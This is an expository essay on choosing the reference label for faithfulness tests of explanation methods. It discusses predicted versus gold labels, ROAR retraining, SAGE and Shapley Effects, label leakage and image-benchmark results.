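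The standard framework at the time, from a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, called for both accuracy and fidelity to the network. Zhou argued that this confused two goals. Rule extraction "using" neural networks aims for accurate rules that people can understand. The network is only a tool for finding them, so fidelity should not count. Rule extraction "for" neural networks aims to understand the network itself, so accuracy should not count. Zhou adds that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable in the second case, because they cannot show how the network works.

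Zhou regarded accurate rules as the main goal and understanding the network as secondary, so this supports using the predicted label only when the question is about the network, as it is supposed to be in a faithfulness test.

Matching the network's predictions conflicts with matching the gold labels only where the network is wrong, so rules that imitate a good network can still be accurate. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the trees that TREPAN built to imitate networks were more accurate on all four tasks than trees that two standard algorithms learned directly from the gold labels. On heart disease, TREPAN's trees were 81.8 per cent accurate, compared with 71.0 and 74.6 per cent for the others.

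Unlike extracted rules, highlighted words do not produce an answer by themselves. The evaluator has to run the model on the reduced input, so the result also depends on how the model handles mangled text. Written explanations are closer to rules in this respect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to slightly altered questions. It also compares simple stand-in models with a language model's explanations of its own answers.

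### Explaining mistakes

Developers often want an explanation because the model has made an error. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses the explanation of an error to find a spurious feature and stop the model from relying on it. An unfaithful explanation could lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

Suppose a spam filter gives a genuine email a 0.90 probability of being spam. One explanation method highlights "invoice", and deleting that word lowers the probability to 0.20. Another highlights "regards", and deleting that word lowers the probability only to 0.88.

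| Highlighted word | Removal score against "spam" (predicted label) | Removal score against "genuine" (gold label) |
|---|---|---|
| "invoice" | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| "regards" | +0.02 | −0.02 |

A higher score is meant to be better, so the gold-label score ranks "regards" first, even though that word had almost no effect. It ranks the method that found the cause of the error last, because that method found the cause. A developer who knows which emails the filter misclassified could reverse the sign of the score on those emails, but in a two-class task that turns the gold-label score back into the predicted-label score.

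Keep tests have a similar problem. If a model answers wrongly when given the whole text but correctly when given only the highlights, the test shows that it can use those words on their own, but not that it used them when given the whole text. Lyu and colleagues draw the same distinction for information inside a model, noting that a translation model may encode the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate.

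Some evaluators exclude the model's errors. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, compared twelve explanation methods on eight types of graph neural network, but explained only inputs that the network had classified correctly. They also discarded networks with a training accuracy below 95 per cent, to avoid explaining models that had not learned anything sensible. A developer therefore cannot use their results to choose a method for investigating a mistake.

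### Missing and mistaken gold labels

Getting the predicted label takes one run of the model, so an evaluator can test explanations on any input, including unlabelled inputs from deployment and artificial ones like TREPAN's. Longa and colleagues computed their scores only on training data because they said they needed labels. But the sufficiency and comprehensiveness formulas require only a class to track, and this can be the class the model predicts.

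Datasets also contain wrong gold labels. In a two-class task, we can work out what these do to an average probability score. Let G be the gold-label average that an evaluator would get if every label were correct. A wrong label reverses the sign of the score on that input, so if a share η of the labels is wrong at random, the expected average is

(1 − η)·G − η·G = (1 − 2η)·G

If 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, every method's average shrinks by 20 per cent, and so does the gap between any two methods. This does not change the expected ranking but makes it harder to detect. Systematic mistakes can change the ranking. For example, if annotators often misread sarcastic reviews that the classifier labels correctly, a method will lose points for explaining those reviews well.

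None of this affects the predicted-label score of a trained model. Wrong training labels do affect what the model learns, but a faithful explanation should show what the model learned from them.

### The reasons for a refused loan

People affected by a decision have a claim to the reasons for it, and in the United States people refused credit have a legal right to them. Shanklin and colleagues trace the lender's duty to state the principal reasons to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, confirmed that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that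 guidance in 2025, but the duty remains in place after a 2026 revision of Regulation B.

The lender's duty is to explain the decision it made, even if that decision was a mistake. Suppose a model predicts that an applicant will default because her credit file wrongly lists a missed payment. She needs to know that this was the reason so she can have the file corrected. According to Shanklin and colleagues, one purpose of these notices is to help applicants correct errors. Another is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Explanations can only serve that purpose if they are faithful, and Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on features such as race and gender.

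Lenders would usually have no gold label anyway for the applicants who need a notice of refusal. The gold label would be whether the applicant repaid the loan, and refused applicants never get the loan.

In lending, the predicted label may differ from the decision that needs explaining, because lenders do not have to follow the class the model ranks first. A lender might refuse anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 10 per cent. An applicant at 20 per cent would then be refused, even though the model's top class is "will repay". To assess an explanation of that refusal, the evaluator should track the probability of default. Shanklin and colleagues do the equivalent in their analysis of credit notices, where a higher score always means stronger support for refusal.

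Even with the right reference, it may be unclear which reasons are the principal ones. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that divides the difference between an applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Both rankings explain the refusal, so changing the reference label would not resolve the disagreement.

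### When the user's question is about the world

The most serious objection to using the predicted label is that the score doesn't measure whether the highlighted features carry real information about the world. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a mark that one hospital's X-ray machine prints on its images. An explanation that highlights the mark could get a near-perfect score, although the mark contains no information about the patient's lungs. A doctor who took the high score as a sign that the mark was medically relevant would be misled.

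But the fault is in the network, and the explanation has revealed it. If the score fell whenever a highlighted feature was medically irrelevant, evaluators would choose methods that hide this kind of problem. A doctor needs to know what evidence a diagnosis was based on before judging whether that evidence is relevant.

Some users do need an answer about the world, such as those *using* a network to find accurate rules, in Zhou's sense, or to make scientific discoveries. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts loan applicants, who want to know why a model made its prediction, with scientists who study gene activity. It compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. Interventional values give credit only to features the model uses. Observational values account for correlations, so a feature can get credit because it tends to occur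 with one the model uses. Interventional values were the better guide to changing a loan model's prediction, while observational values found more of the truly relevant genes when the model relied on only a few features.

If two genes are always active together and the model uses only one of them, a faithful explanation leaves out the other, which may be the one that causes the disease. A scientist may not have to give up faithfulness to find that gene. In the same study, interventional values recovered more of the relevant genes when the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weight over correlated features.

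Scientists also need to check the model's predictions against gold labels to know whether it is right about the data. Even high accuracy may not show that the features a model uses matter outside the dataset. Lyu and colleagues describe datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. Models do decently on them after reading only the second sentence, because they exploit accidental patterns in how people wrote the examples. An explanation that highlights those patterns could score well against the gold label too, since the patterns do help predict the recorded answers. Scientists need new data or an experiment to find out whether a feature matters outside the dataset.

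## When is the gold label the right reference?

Like scientists looking for disease genes, a hospital that uses a model to predict how long operations will take needs to know about the true outcome as well as the model. It needs to find out which inputs make the predictions more accurate and which have started to make them worse, and it can only do this by comparing the predictions with how long the operations really took.

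Gold labels can show which features make a particular model accurate, and which carry information about the real outcome, whether or not the model uses them. Neither is quite the same as which features the model relied on, and in the simple example below, all three differ.

### Loss against the label, loss against the output

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, catalogue 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. They describe each method by how it removes features, which model behavior it tracks as features are removed, and how it summarizes the results. The tracked behavior can depend on a reference. Many methods track the prediction, but others track a loss, which measures how far an output is from some target.

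Write F(X) for the model's output on the full input, F(X_S) for its output when only the features in the set S are available, ℓ for the loss, and E for the average over the data. The target can be the gold label or the model's own full output:

v(S) = −E[ℓ(F(X_S), Y)]

w(S) = −E[ℓ(F(X_S), F(X))]

The minus signs make higher values better. v(S) measures how well the model predicts the gold label from the features in S, and w(S) measures how closely its output from those features matches its output on the full input. If F outputs a class and the loss is 1 when that class differs from the target and 0 when it matches, then v(S) is reduced-input accuracy minus 1 and w(S) is agreement minus 1. The two formulas therefore extend the choice between y and ŷ to models that output probabilities or quantities.

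Established methods fall on both sides:

| Target of the loss | Explains one input | Explains the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | LossSHAP, CXPlain | SAGE, permutation tests |
| Model's full output | L2X, REAL-X | Shapley Effects |

A permutation test shuffles one feature's values among the inputs and measures how much the loss rises. L2X and REAL-X look for a small set of features that reproduces the model's output. Shapley Effects, which Owen proposed in 2014, divide the variance of the model's output among its inputs. According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), they were a response to the difficulty of interpreting older measures when inputs are correlated. The "phenomenon" focus in GraphFramEx also uses the gold label as its reference, but it behaves differently because it takes absolute values.

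*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE and defines a feature's importance as the predictive power it contributes. The paper also shows that Shapley Effects are SAGE with squared loss and the model's output, instead of the label, as the reference.

### A feature that makes the model worse

An original calculation with two features, using the formulas above, shows how much this substitution can matter. Let X1 and X2 be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true outcome is Y = X1, so X2 is irrelevant, but the model has learned f = X1 + X2. The loss is the squared difference, and removing a feature replaces it with its mean, 0.

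| Features available | Model's output | v (against the label) | w (against the output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| X1 only | X1 | 0 | −1 |
| X2 only | X2 | −2 | −1 |
| Both | X1 + X2 | −1 | 0 |

With only X2 available, for example, the error against the label is X2 − X1, and the average of its square is 2.

SAGE and Shapley Effects both use the Shapley value to turn such a table into one score per feature. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the total when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Here there are only two orders. With the label as the reference, adding X2 first lowers v from −1 to −2, and adding it after X1 lowers v from 0 to −1, so its Shapley value is −1. Adding X1 raises v by 1 in either order, so its Shapley value is +1. With the output as the reference, adding either feature raises w by 1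 in both orders, so both have a Shapley value of +1.

The output score shows that the model uses X2 exactly as much as X1, and the label score shows that using X2 does harm. The label scores add up to zero because the harm from X2 cancels the benefit from X1. With an average squared error of 1, the model does no better than always predicting 0.

Covert and colleagues also define a "universal" predictive power, which measures how well the best possible model could predict the outcome from each set of features. The best model would ignore X2, so X2's universal score is 0.

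| Question | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| What does this model's output depend on? | +1 | +1 |
| What makes this model accurate? | +1 | −1 |
| What carries information about the outcome? | +1 | 0 |

An explanation that gives X2 the same rank as X1 describes the model correctly. A test that penalizes this explanation because X2 does not help predict the outcome addresses one of the other two questions.

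A permutation test would give X2 yet another score, a rise in loss of 0, because shuffling X2 replaces one irrelevant number with another and leaves the average squared error at 1. A feature that the model ignores would also score 0. If we measured the loss against the model's original output instead, shuffling X2 would raise the loss from 0 to 2, and we could tell that the model uses X2.

SAGE and Shapley Effects give identical scores when the loss is squared error and the model predicts the average outcome for each input, which is the best it can do. Such a model can still be wrong about almost every input. Suppose the true outcome is X1 plus random noise and the model is f = X1. The noise adds the same amount to the loss whichever features are available, so it cancels and both references give X1 a score of +1. The error rate limited how far agreement and reduced-input accuracy could differ,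 but these average scores differ only if the errors depend on the features, as they do when the model mistakenly adds X2.

### Monitoring a model after deployment

LossSHAP applies the Shapley value to the loss on a single input. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used it to monitor a model that predicted the duration of hospital procedures. The researchers trained the model on one year of data and simulated its use over the next three. To imitate a common kind of data error, they made rooms 6 and 13, two of the operating rooms, trade labels in the last third of the data. The model's overall loss did not reveal the problem, but the contribution of the "room 6" feature to the loss changed sharply.

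The same method found two problems that nobody had planted. A spike in the loss from the general anesthesia feature revealed a temporary configuration fault in the electronic medical records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, at first made predictions more accurate but gradually came to make them less accurate. New technology and staffing had changed how long procedures for the condition took.

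An output score might not reveal that last problem at all. The relationship between the patient records and the real durations had changed, but the model had not, so the same records would produce the same predictions and output scores as before. The gold labels are also easy to get in this case, because the hospital learns the true duration as soon as the procedure ends.

SAGE can find similar faults across a whole dataset. Covert and colleagues corrupted a bank's marketing data by moving every month forward by one, and the importance score for the month fell well below its value on the clean data. They also recorded phone call lengths in the wrong units, and the score for call length revealed that error.

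### What retraining measures

ROAR, the remove-and-retrain procedure, tests a newly trained model rather than the original. It rates an explanation method more highly when accuracy on gold labels falls further.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced ROAR, gives a reason for retraining. An image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent when the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant color. A new classifier trained on similarly damaged images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because it was unfamiliar with such images.

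In tests of this procedure on three image datasets, several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Integrated gradients add up a model's sensitivity to each pixel as the input changes from a blank image to the real one. Only some methods that combine many noisy estimates clearly beat the random ranking.

But a new model can learn to use features that the original model ignored. Suppose an explanation correctly reports that f = X1 + X2 depends on X2. If the experimenter removes X2 and retrains, the new model can learn f = X1 and predict perfectly. The explanation would then fail under ROAR, although the original model relied on X2 as much as on X1. *GANMEX* (2020) uses ROAR but describes it as more an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

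The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that the method tests a different model from the original, but argues that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This is a good argument for a fixed set of features, because if no model can match the original's accuracy without them, the original must have been getting information from them. But stable accuracy doesn't show that the removed features were uninformative to the original, since other features may carry the same information. To address this, the paper recommends removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed.

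Sarpong and Commey still call ROAR one of the more defensible criteria for faithfulness because it controls for the unfamiliarity of damaged inputs. This is an advantage over running the original model on them. *GInX-Eval* makes the same case for graphs, using a model that predicts whether molecules are toxic. When the researchers kept only the explanatory parts of a toxic molecule, the model's internal representation of the fragment was closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The prediction could therefore change because the model had never seen such fragments, rather than because the explanation was bad. To address this, *GInX-Eval* fine-tunes the model on reduced graphs, continuing its training instead of starting again, and then measures accuracy on true labels.

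Even if the retrained model is familiar with the modified inputs, however, its score may not be specific to the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an attribution can get a better ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. In their counterexample, the input is two independent coin flips, and the first is the gold label. If the original model relies on the second flip, a correct attribution names that flip. Removing it leaves the first flip in the input, so the retrained model is perfectly accurate. Removing the first flip instead leaves the retrained model guessing, so an attribution that always names the first flip, whatever the original model does, gets the better score.

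A similar effect occurred with photographs of birds. A retrained classifier was 71.0 per cent accurate when half of each image was removed as scattered random pixels, but only 28.2 per cent accurate when half was removed as a single random rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the model, but a rectangle is more likely to hide the whole bird. Blurring an attribution also makes the removed pixels form more compact patches. Across three datasets, blurring lowered retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Since blurring cannot add information about the model, a better ROAR score is weak evidence of a more faithful attribution.

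### Repairs that move back towards the original model

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) introduces a recursive version of ROAR to handle redundant words. This version removes some of the top-ranked words, retrains the model, ranks the remaining words again, and repeats. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", "wonderful" can rank highly once "great" is gone.

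Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that a retrained classifier can infer the label from the shape of the removed area. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, and removing it leaves a blank patch in the same place. The new classifier can learn that a patch on the left means "left", so accuracy stays high and the attribution gets a bad score. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) raises a related concern about predictions encoded in the choice of features. Rong and colleagues make the patch harder to detect by filling it with values estimated from neighboring pixels plus noise. This let them skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which reduced computation by up to 99 per cent. Their method, ROAD, therefore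 tests the original model rather than a retrained one, but scoring it by accuracy still uses the gold label as the reference. Blurring also improved ROAD scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) traces some of ROAR's surprising results to features with negative scores. Such features count against the explained class, often because they are stronger evidence for another class. ROAR removes the features with the highest positive scores first, so the negative ones remain and can help a newly trained model find the right answer. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest. They argue that this tests whether an explanation found the features that influenced the model, rather than whether it found all the features relevant to the task.

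Keeping features does not fully achieve this change if the whole model is retrained, because the retrained model could still learn to use highlighted features that the original ignored. Cai and colleagues therefore also propose retraining only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. This preserves most of the original model and is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

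In small experiments, integrated gradients ranked first in every version of their test that keeps the top-ranked features, whereas all three methods they tested did worse than random under ROAR. They regard this as an improvement because theory predicts that integrated gradients will rank first. That argument gives the new test only modest support, because it assumes part of what the test is meant to find out. On one large image model, integrated gradients were almost indistinguishable from random even under the new test.

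Another option is to train the original model to handle missing inputs before explaining it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by fine-tuning language models on text with some words masked. The evaluator can then mask words and test the same model that produced the explanation, without retraining it.

### Could ROAR retrain on predicted labels?

None of these repairs replaces the gold label with the predicted label in ROAR's training data, and there does not seem to be a published version of ROAR that does. The change would be simple. In the procedure as Song and colleagues describe it, the experimenter already explains the predicted class, then retrains and scores on the gold label. The alternative would be to retrain and score on the original model's predictions.

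This would solve the problem with X2. The new models would be trained to reproduce X1 + X2, so removing either feature would leave an average squared error of 1, and both would correctly count as important.

Retraining on predicted labels would not solve the problem of redundant features. If two features are exact copies and the original model uses only one, a new model can reproduce its predictions from the other. The shape of a blank patch could also still reveal the answer. Retraining would therefore measure which features carry information about the model's output. This is closer to faithfulness than measuring information about the true outcome, but it still doesn't identify which features the model used.

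Some methods already train a second model on the first model's outputs, but for other purposes. L2X and REAL-X, as Covert and colleagues describe them, train a surrogate to match the original model's predictions when some features are missing. They use the surrogate to produce explanations, whereas ROAR uses its new models to test them. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), a student model learns to imitate a teacher with the help of explanations during training, and is scored on how often it agrees with the teacher on new inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) similarly trains a smaller student on a question-answering model's answers. Both studies train the student on predicted labels, but they test whether explanations help it learn, not the effect of removing the highlighted features.

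### Importance for performance

Scores like SAGE and ROAR would be less likely to mislead if papers called them measures of a feature's importance for performance, not measures of faithfulness. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) already uses a similar term, "model reliance", for how much models rely on a variable "to achieve accuracy". *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) uses "loss-based feature importance" and studies the best possible predictor, because it aims to understand the process that generated the data rather than a particular model.

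A reasonable reply is that many users want this information and care little about what a model relied on when it made mistakes. A clinic deciding which blood tests to stop ordering needs to know how much accuracy it would lose without each one. The clinic could also train a new model after dropping a test, so retraining on gold labels would match its decision.

Retraining is also a sensible way to check a method meant to measure predictive power. Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by training new models on thousands of different feature sets and comparing each model's performance with the total importance of its features. The correlation was 0.99 on the bank marketing data but only 0.49 on images of handwritten digits, where no method they tested did better.

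If a blood test adds nothing to accuracy, the clinic can reasonably drop it from its next model. But if the current model relied on that test when it classified a patient as high-risk, a faithful explanation to her still has to include it.

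## What happens when the explanation method is itself given the label?

The comparisons so far have mostly varied the reference label. But methods such as LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP also take the class to explain as an input. If the evaluator supplies the gold label y, the method has information that the model did not have when it made its prediction.

With two options for the explained class and two for the reference label, an evaluator can run four different keep tests.

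| Explained class | Scored against ŷ | Scored against y |
|---|---|---|
| ŷ | Do the features that support the prediction reproduce it? | Do the features that support the prediction lead to the correct answer? |
| y | Do the features that support the correct answer reproduce the prediction? | Do the features that support the correct answer lead to it? |

All four tests give the same result on examples the model classifies correctly, so switching the explained class can change a method's agreement or reduced-input accuracy by at most the model's error rate, ε.

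### A coin and two signals

An original example shows the effect the extra information can have. Suppose y is the result of a fair coin toss. The model sees two signals, each of which matches y with probability 0.8, independently of the other given y, and it uses them optimally. The signals agree on 68 per cent of tosses, and the model gives the result they indicate a probability of 0.94. They conflict on the other 32 per cent, where the model gives each result a probability of 0.5 and predicts heads by default. Overall, it is right 80 per cent of the time.

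An explanation can show only one signal, and the model then gives a probability of 0.8 to the outcome that signal indicates. A method that explains the predicted label ŷ always shows a signal that indicates ŷ, since at least one does. A method that explains the gold label y shows a signal that matches the coin, except on the 4 per cent of tosses where both signals are wrong.

The table also gives a log score, the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the reference label, averaged over all tosses. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 0.5 gives −0.693.

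| What the model sees | Agreement | Log score against ŷ | Accuracy | Log score against y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 100% | −0.263 | 80% | −0.374 |
| One signal, chosen to support ŷ | 100% | −0.223 | 80% | −0.500 |
| One signal, chosen to support y | 84% | −0.445 | 96% | −0.279 |

Explaining the gold label y raises the model's accuracy from 80 to 96 per cent, although the model now sees less. No analysis of the two signals could produce this gain, because together they support only 80 per cent accuracy. The extra 16 points come from label leakage. On tosses where the signals conflicted and the model had guessed wrong, the method hid the signal that contradicted the correct answer.

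Explaining ŷ causes a similar problem with confidence. When the signals conflict, showing only one of them raises the model's confidence from 0.5 to 0.8, so someone who saw only the explanation would mistake a guess for a fairly safe prediction. The log score against ŷ rewards this added confidence and rises above its value for the full input. The log score against y falls, and more than half of that fall comes from the tosses with conflicting signals.

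### What a method can and cannot leak

*Don't be fooled* proves three general results about leakage. Two compare how well the highlighted features and the full input predict the gold label, using the average log score of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The other concerns the probability of the predicted class on particular inputs.

According to the paper's first result, a method that receives the gold label y can select features that predict y better than the full input does. The proof uses one feature that varies between 0 and 1, where higher values make class 1 more likely, and another that never changes. The method shows the varying feature when it supports the gold label and the constant one when it doesn't. The probability of the gold label is then never lower than with the full input, and is often higher. In the paper's hypothetical medical case, a patient whose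 notes include "denies chest pain" has a 55 per cent chance of returning to hospital. If the highlights leave out "denies", the chance might appear to be 80 per cent.

A method without access to y cannot achieve this kind of improvement on average. It computes its explanation from the input x, and processing x cannot add information about y. The same is true of methods that receive ŷ, because the model computes ŷ from x.

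However, this limit applies to an ideal predictor, and a real model can do better with less input. The model f = X1 + X2 in the previous section became more accurate when X2 was removed, without any label leakage. If a model is more accurate on highlights than on full inputs, the cause could be leakage or a flaw in the model.

The third result is that a method that explains ŷ can make ŷ look more likely than the full input does, at least for some inputs. In the proof's example, the true probability of the predicted class is 0.5 on some inputs and 1 on others. The highlights raise this probability from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.9 on half of all inputs, but lower it from 1 to 0.75 on another 40 per cent, so the average rises only from 0.70 to 0.74.

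This result is limited because other short explanations can have the same effect. Suppose the model in the coin example settled conflicts by following the first signal. A method that always showed the first signal, without using any label, would also raise the model's confidence from 0.5 to 0.8 whenever the signals conflicted. So explaining ŷ does not protect against overstated confidence, but it takes experiments to find out whether it overstates confidence more than other ways of choosing features do.

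### Ten methods on medical data

*Don't be fooled* compares seven methods that explain one class with three that it calls distribution-aware. Distribution-aware methods look for features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their values on the full input, so they have no explained class. SHAP-KL, for example, gives each feature a Shapley value for how much it helps to reproduce those probabilities. When the signals about the coin conflict, nothing in such a method's objective favors the signal that supports heads.

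The researchers used three datasets, one for each task: detecting a fault in the heart's electrical conduction from an electrocardiogram, grading diabetic eye disease from a photograph of the retina, and predicting from a discharge summary whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. For each case, they revealed the features in steps, from none to all, starting with the top-ranked, and recorded the log score against the gold label. They ran these partial inputs through a surrogate instead of the original model. They had trained the surrogate on randomly masked inputs, so it had already processed inputs with missing features. On full inputs, it performed about as well as the original model.

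In one experiment, the seven class-specific methods explained the gold label. On all three datasets, many of these methods scored higher with only some of the features than with all the features. Leakage would produce this result, but so could a surrogate that was better at handling small sets of features.

The distribution-aware methods help separate these explanations, since they cannot leak y on average. SHAP-KL and its faster version, FastSHAP-KL, mostly stayed below the full-input score, though FastSHAP-KL slightly exceeded it on the retinal photographs and SHAP-KL did so on the discharge summaries. The researchers treat these small excesses as an estimate of the surrogate's error. The class-specific methods exceeded the score by more, so leakage is probably the main cause of their excesses. The estimate is rough, because the surrogate's error may depend on which features a method selects.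 On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, SHAP-KL also stayed within the full-input score, while its class-specific counterpart, SHAP-S, exceeded it.

In the other experiment, the class-specific methods explained ŷ instead, while the reference remained y. The table gives each method's average log score over all steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

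| Method | Explains | Heart tracings | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | All classes | −0.075 (−0.081 to −0.071) | −1.400 (−1.419 to −1.386) | −0.634 (−0.638 to −0.631) |
| REAL-X | All classes | −0.068 (−0.075 to −0.064) | −1.879 (−1.897 to −1.855) | – |
| SHAP-KL | All classes | −0.073 (−0.080 to −0.066) | −1.596 (−1.619 to −1.578) | −0.618 (−0.623 to −0.613) |
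| FastSHAP | ŷ | −0.088 (−0.097 to −0.082) | −1.851 (−1.879 to −1.825) | −0.627 (−0.632 to −0.623) |
| Grad-CAM | ŷ | −0.069 (−0.076 to −0.064) | −1.988 (−2.018 to −1.962) | – |
| Integrated gradients | ŷ | −0.128 (−0.141 to −0.117) | −1.443 (−1.461 to −1.422) | −0.635 (−0.638 to −0.632) |
| LIME | ŷ | −0.095 (−0.103 to −0.087) | −1.594 (−1.609 to −1.571) | −0.614 (−0.620 to −0.609) |
| SHAP | ŷ | −0.097 (−0.106 to −0.089) | −1.598 (−1.612 to −1.565) | −0.615 (−0.621 to −0.608) |
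| SHAP-S | ŷ | −0.095 (−0.105 to −0.085) | −1.623 (−1.650 to −1.597) | −0.614 (−0.618 to −0.607) |
| SmoothGrad | ŷ | −0.130 (−0.143 to −0.120) | −1.718 (−1.742 to −1.695) | −0.634 (−0.637 to −0.631) |

A distribution-aware method came first on two of the three datasets, but REAL-X's lead over Grad-CAM on the heart tracings was only 0.001, well within the uncertainty. The fairest comparisons are between methods that differ mainly in whether they explain ŷ or all the classes. SHAP-KL clearly beat SHAP-S on the heart tracings, but their intervals overlap on the other two datasets. FastSHAP-KL beat FastSHAP by a wide margin on the retinal photographs and a narrow one on the heart tracings, but did slightly worse on the discharge summaries. Explaining all the classes seems to help on some tasks, but the choice of method often matters more.

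All of these scores measure how well a surrogate can predict the gold label from the highlighted features, not which features the original model relied on.

*Don't be fooled* also defends explaining the same class for every input. A chemist might ask which parts of each molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing, whatever the model predicts for that molecule. This doesn't leak y, because the explained class doesn't depend on whether the molecule works. The same is true for a lender who explains the probability of default for every application.

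### When a model's probabilities can replace gold labels

Once the method has no access to y, the gold-label log score rewards explanations that preserve the model's uncertainty, provided the model's probabilities are right. To see why, take a single input. Let p_c be the true probability of class c given the full input, and q_c the probability that the model assigns to c when it sees only the highlights. Averaged over the gold labels that could occur with this input, the log score is

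Σ p_c log q_c = Σ p_c log p_c − Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c)

The first sum on the right does not depend on the explanation. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in SHAP-KL, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The best explanation is therefore the one whose highlights keep the probabilities of all classes closest to their values on the full input. In the coin example, changing 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the score.

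An evaluator without gold labels can replace p_c with f_c, the model's own probability on the full input, and calculate Σ f_c log q_c. If f_c equals p_c for every input, the two scores have the same expected value for any explanation that does not use y, so they rank such explanation methods in the same order. This can hold even when the model makes many errors. In the coin example, the model's probabilities are exactly right, but it is wrong on a fifth of tosses. SAGE and Shapley Effects coincided in the previous section for the same reason.

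The equivalence requires the model's whole distribution, not just its top class. The coin model's log score is better with one supporting signal than with both signals when measured against ŷ alone (−0.223 versus −0.263), but worse when measured against y (−0.500 versus −0.374).

Calibration in the usual sense isn't enough either. People usually call a model calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. Suppose a new model reads only the first of the two signals about the coin. It is always 80 per cent confident and is right 80 per cent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. One method for explaining it, Method K, always shows the first signal. Another, Method L, shows the first signal when the two agree and nothing when they conflict, in which case the model is at 0.5.

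| Method | Log score against y | Log score against the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| K | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| L | −0.429 | −0.562 |

Method L scores better against the gold label, while method K scores better against the model's probabilities. L hides the first signal on the tosses where that signal is least reliable, which is useful to someone who wants to predict the coin. But it does this with a signal that the model does not use, so K's explanation is more faithful.

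The two references are therefore sure to agree only if the model's probabilities are right for each input, not just on average at each level of confidence. Researchers can rarely check this, because real datasets usually have only one gold label per input.

### Two columns in image benchmarks

Some papers on image classifiers report results for both the "predicted" and the "target" class, where the target is the gold label. In at least one influential paper, only the explained class seems to change between the two, even though the headings suggest a comparison of reference labels.

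Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, tested explanations of a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and uses attention to combine them. They masked between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Their negative test masks the least relevant pixels first, making it a gradual keep test in which a higher area is better. Their positive test masks the most relevant first, making it a gradual removal test in which a lower area is better.

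| Method | Negative, explaining ŷ | Negative, explaining y | Positive, explaining ŷ | Positive, explaining y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 54.16 | 55.04 | 17.03 | 16.04 |
| Rollout | 53.1 | – | 20.05 | – |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 50.49 | 19.64 | 19.64 |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | – | 23.99 | – |
| LRP | 43.49 | 43.49 | 41.94 | 41.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 42.02 | 34.06 | 33.56 |

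Chefer and colleagues' method improved slightly on both tests when it explained y, and the order of the methods did not change.

Several details indicate that the reference was y throughout. The paper describes both tests as measuring top-1 accuracy, the share of images classified correctly. It leaves rollout and raw attention out of the target results because they produce the same map for every class. If the reference had changed, the same map would generally have received a different score, which would have been a reason to report it. The two versions of LRP, which in practice also give nearly the same map for every class, have almost identical scores in both columns.

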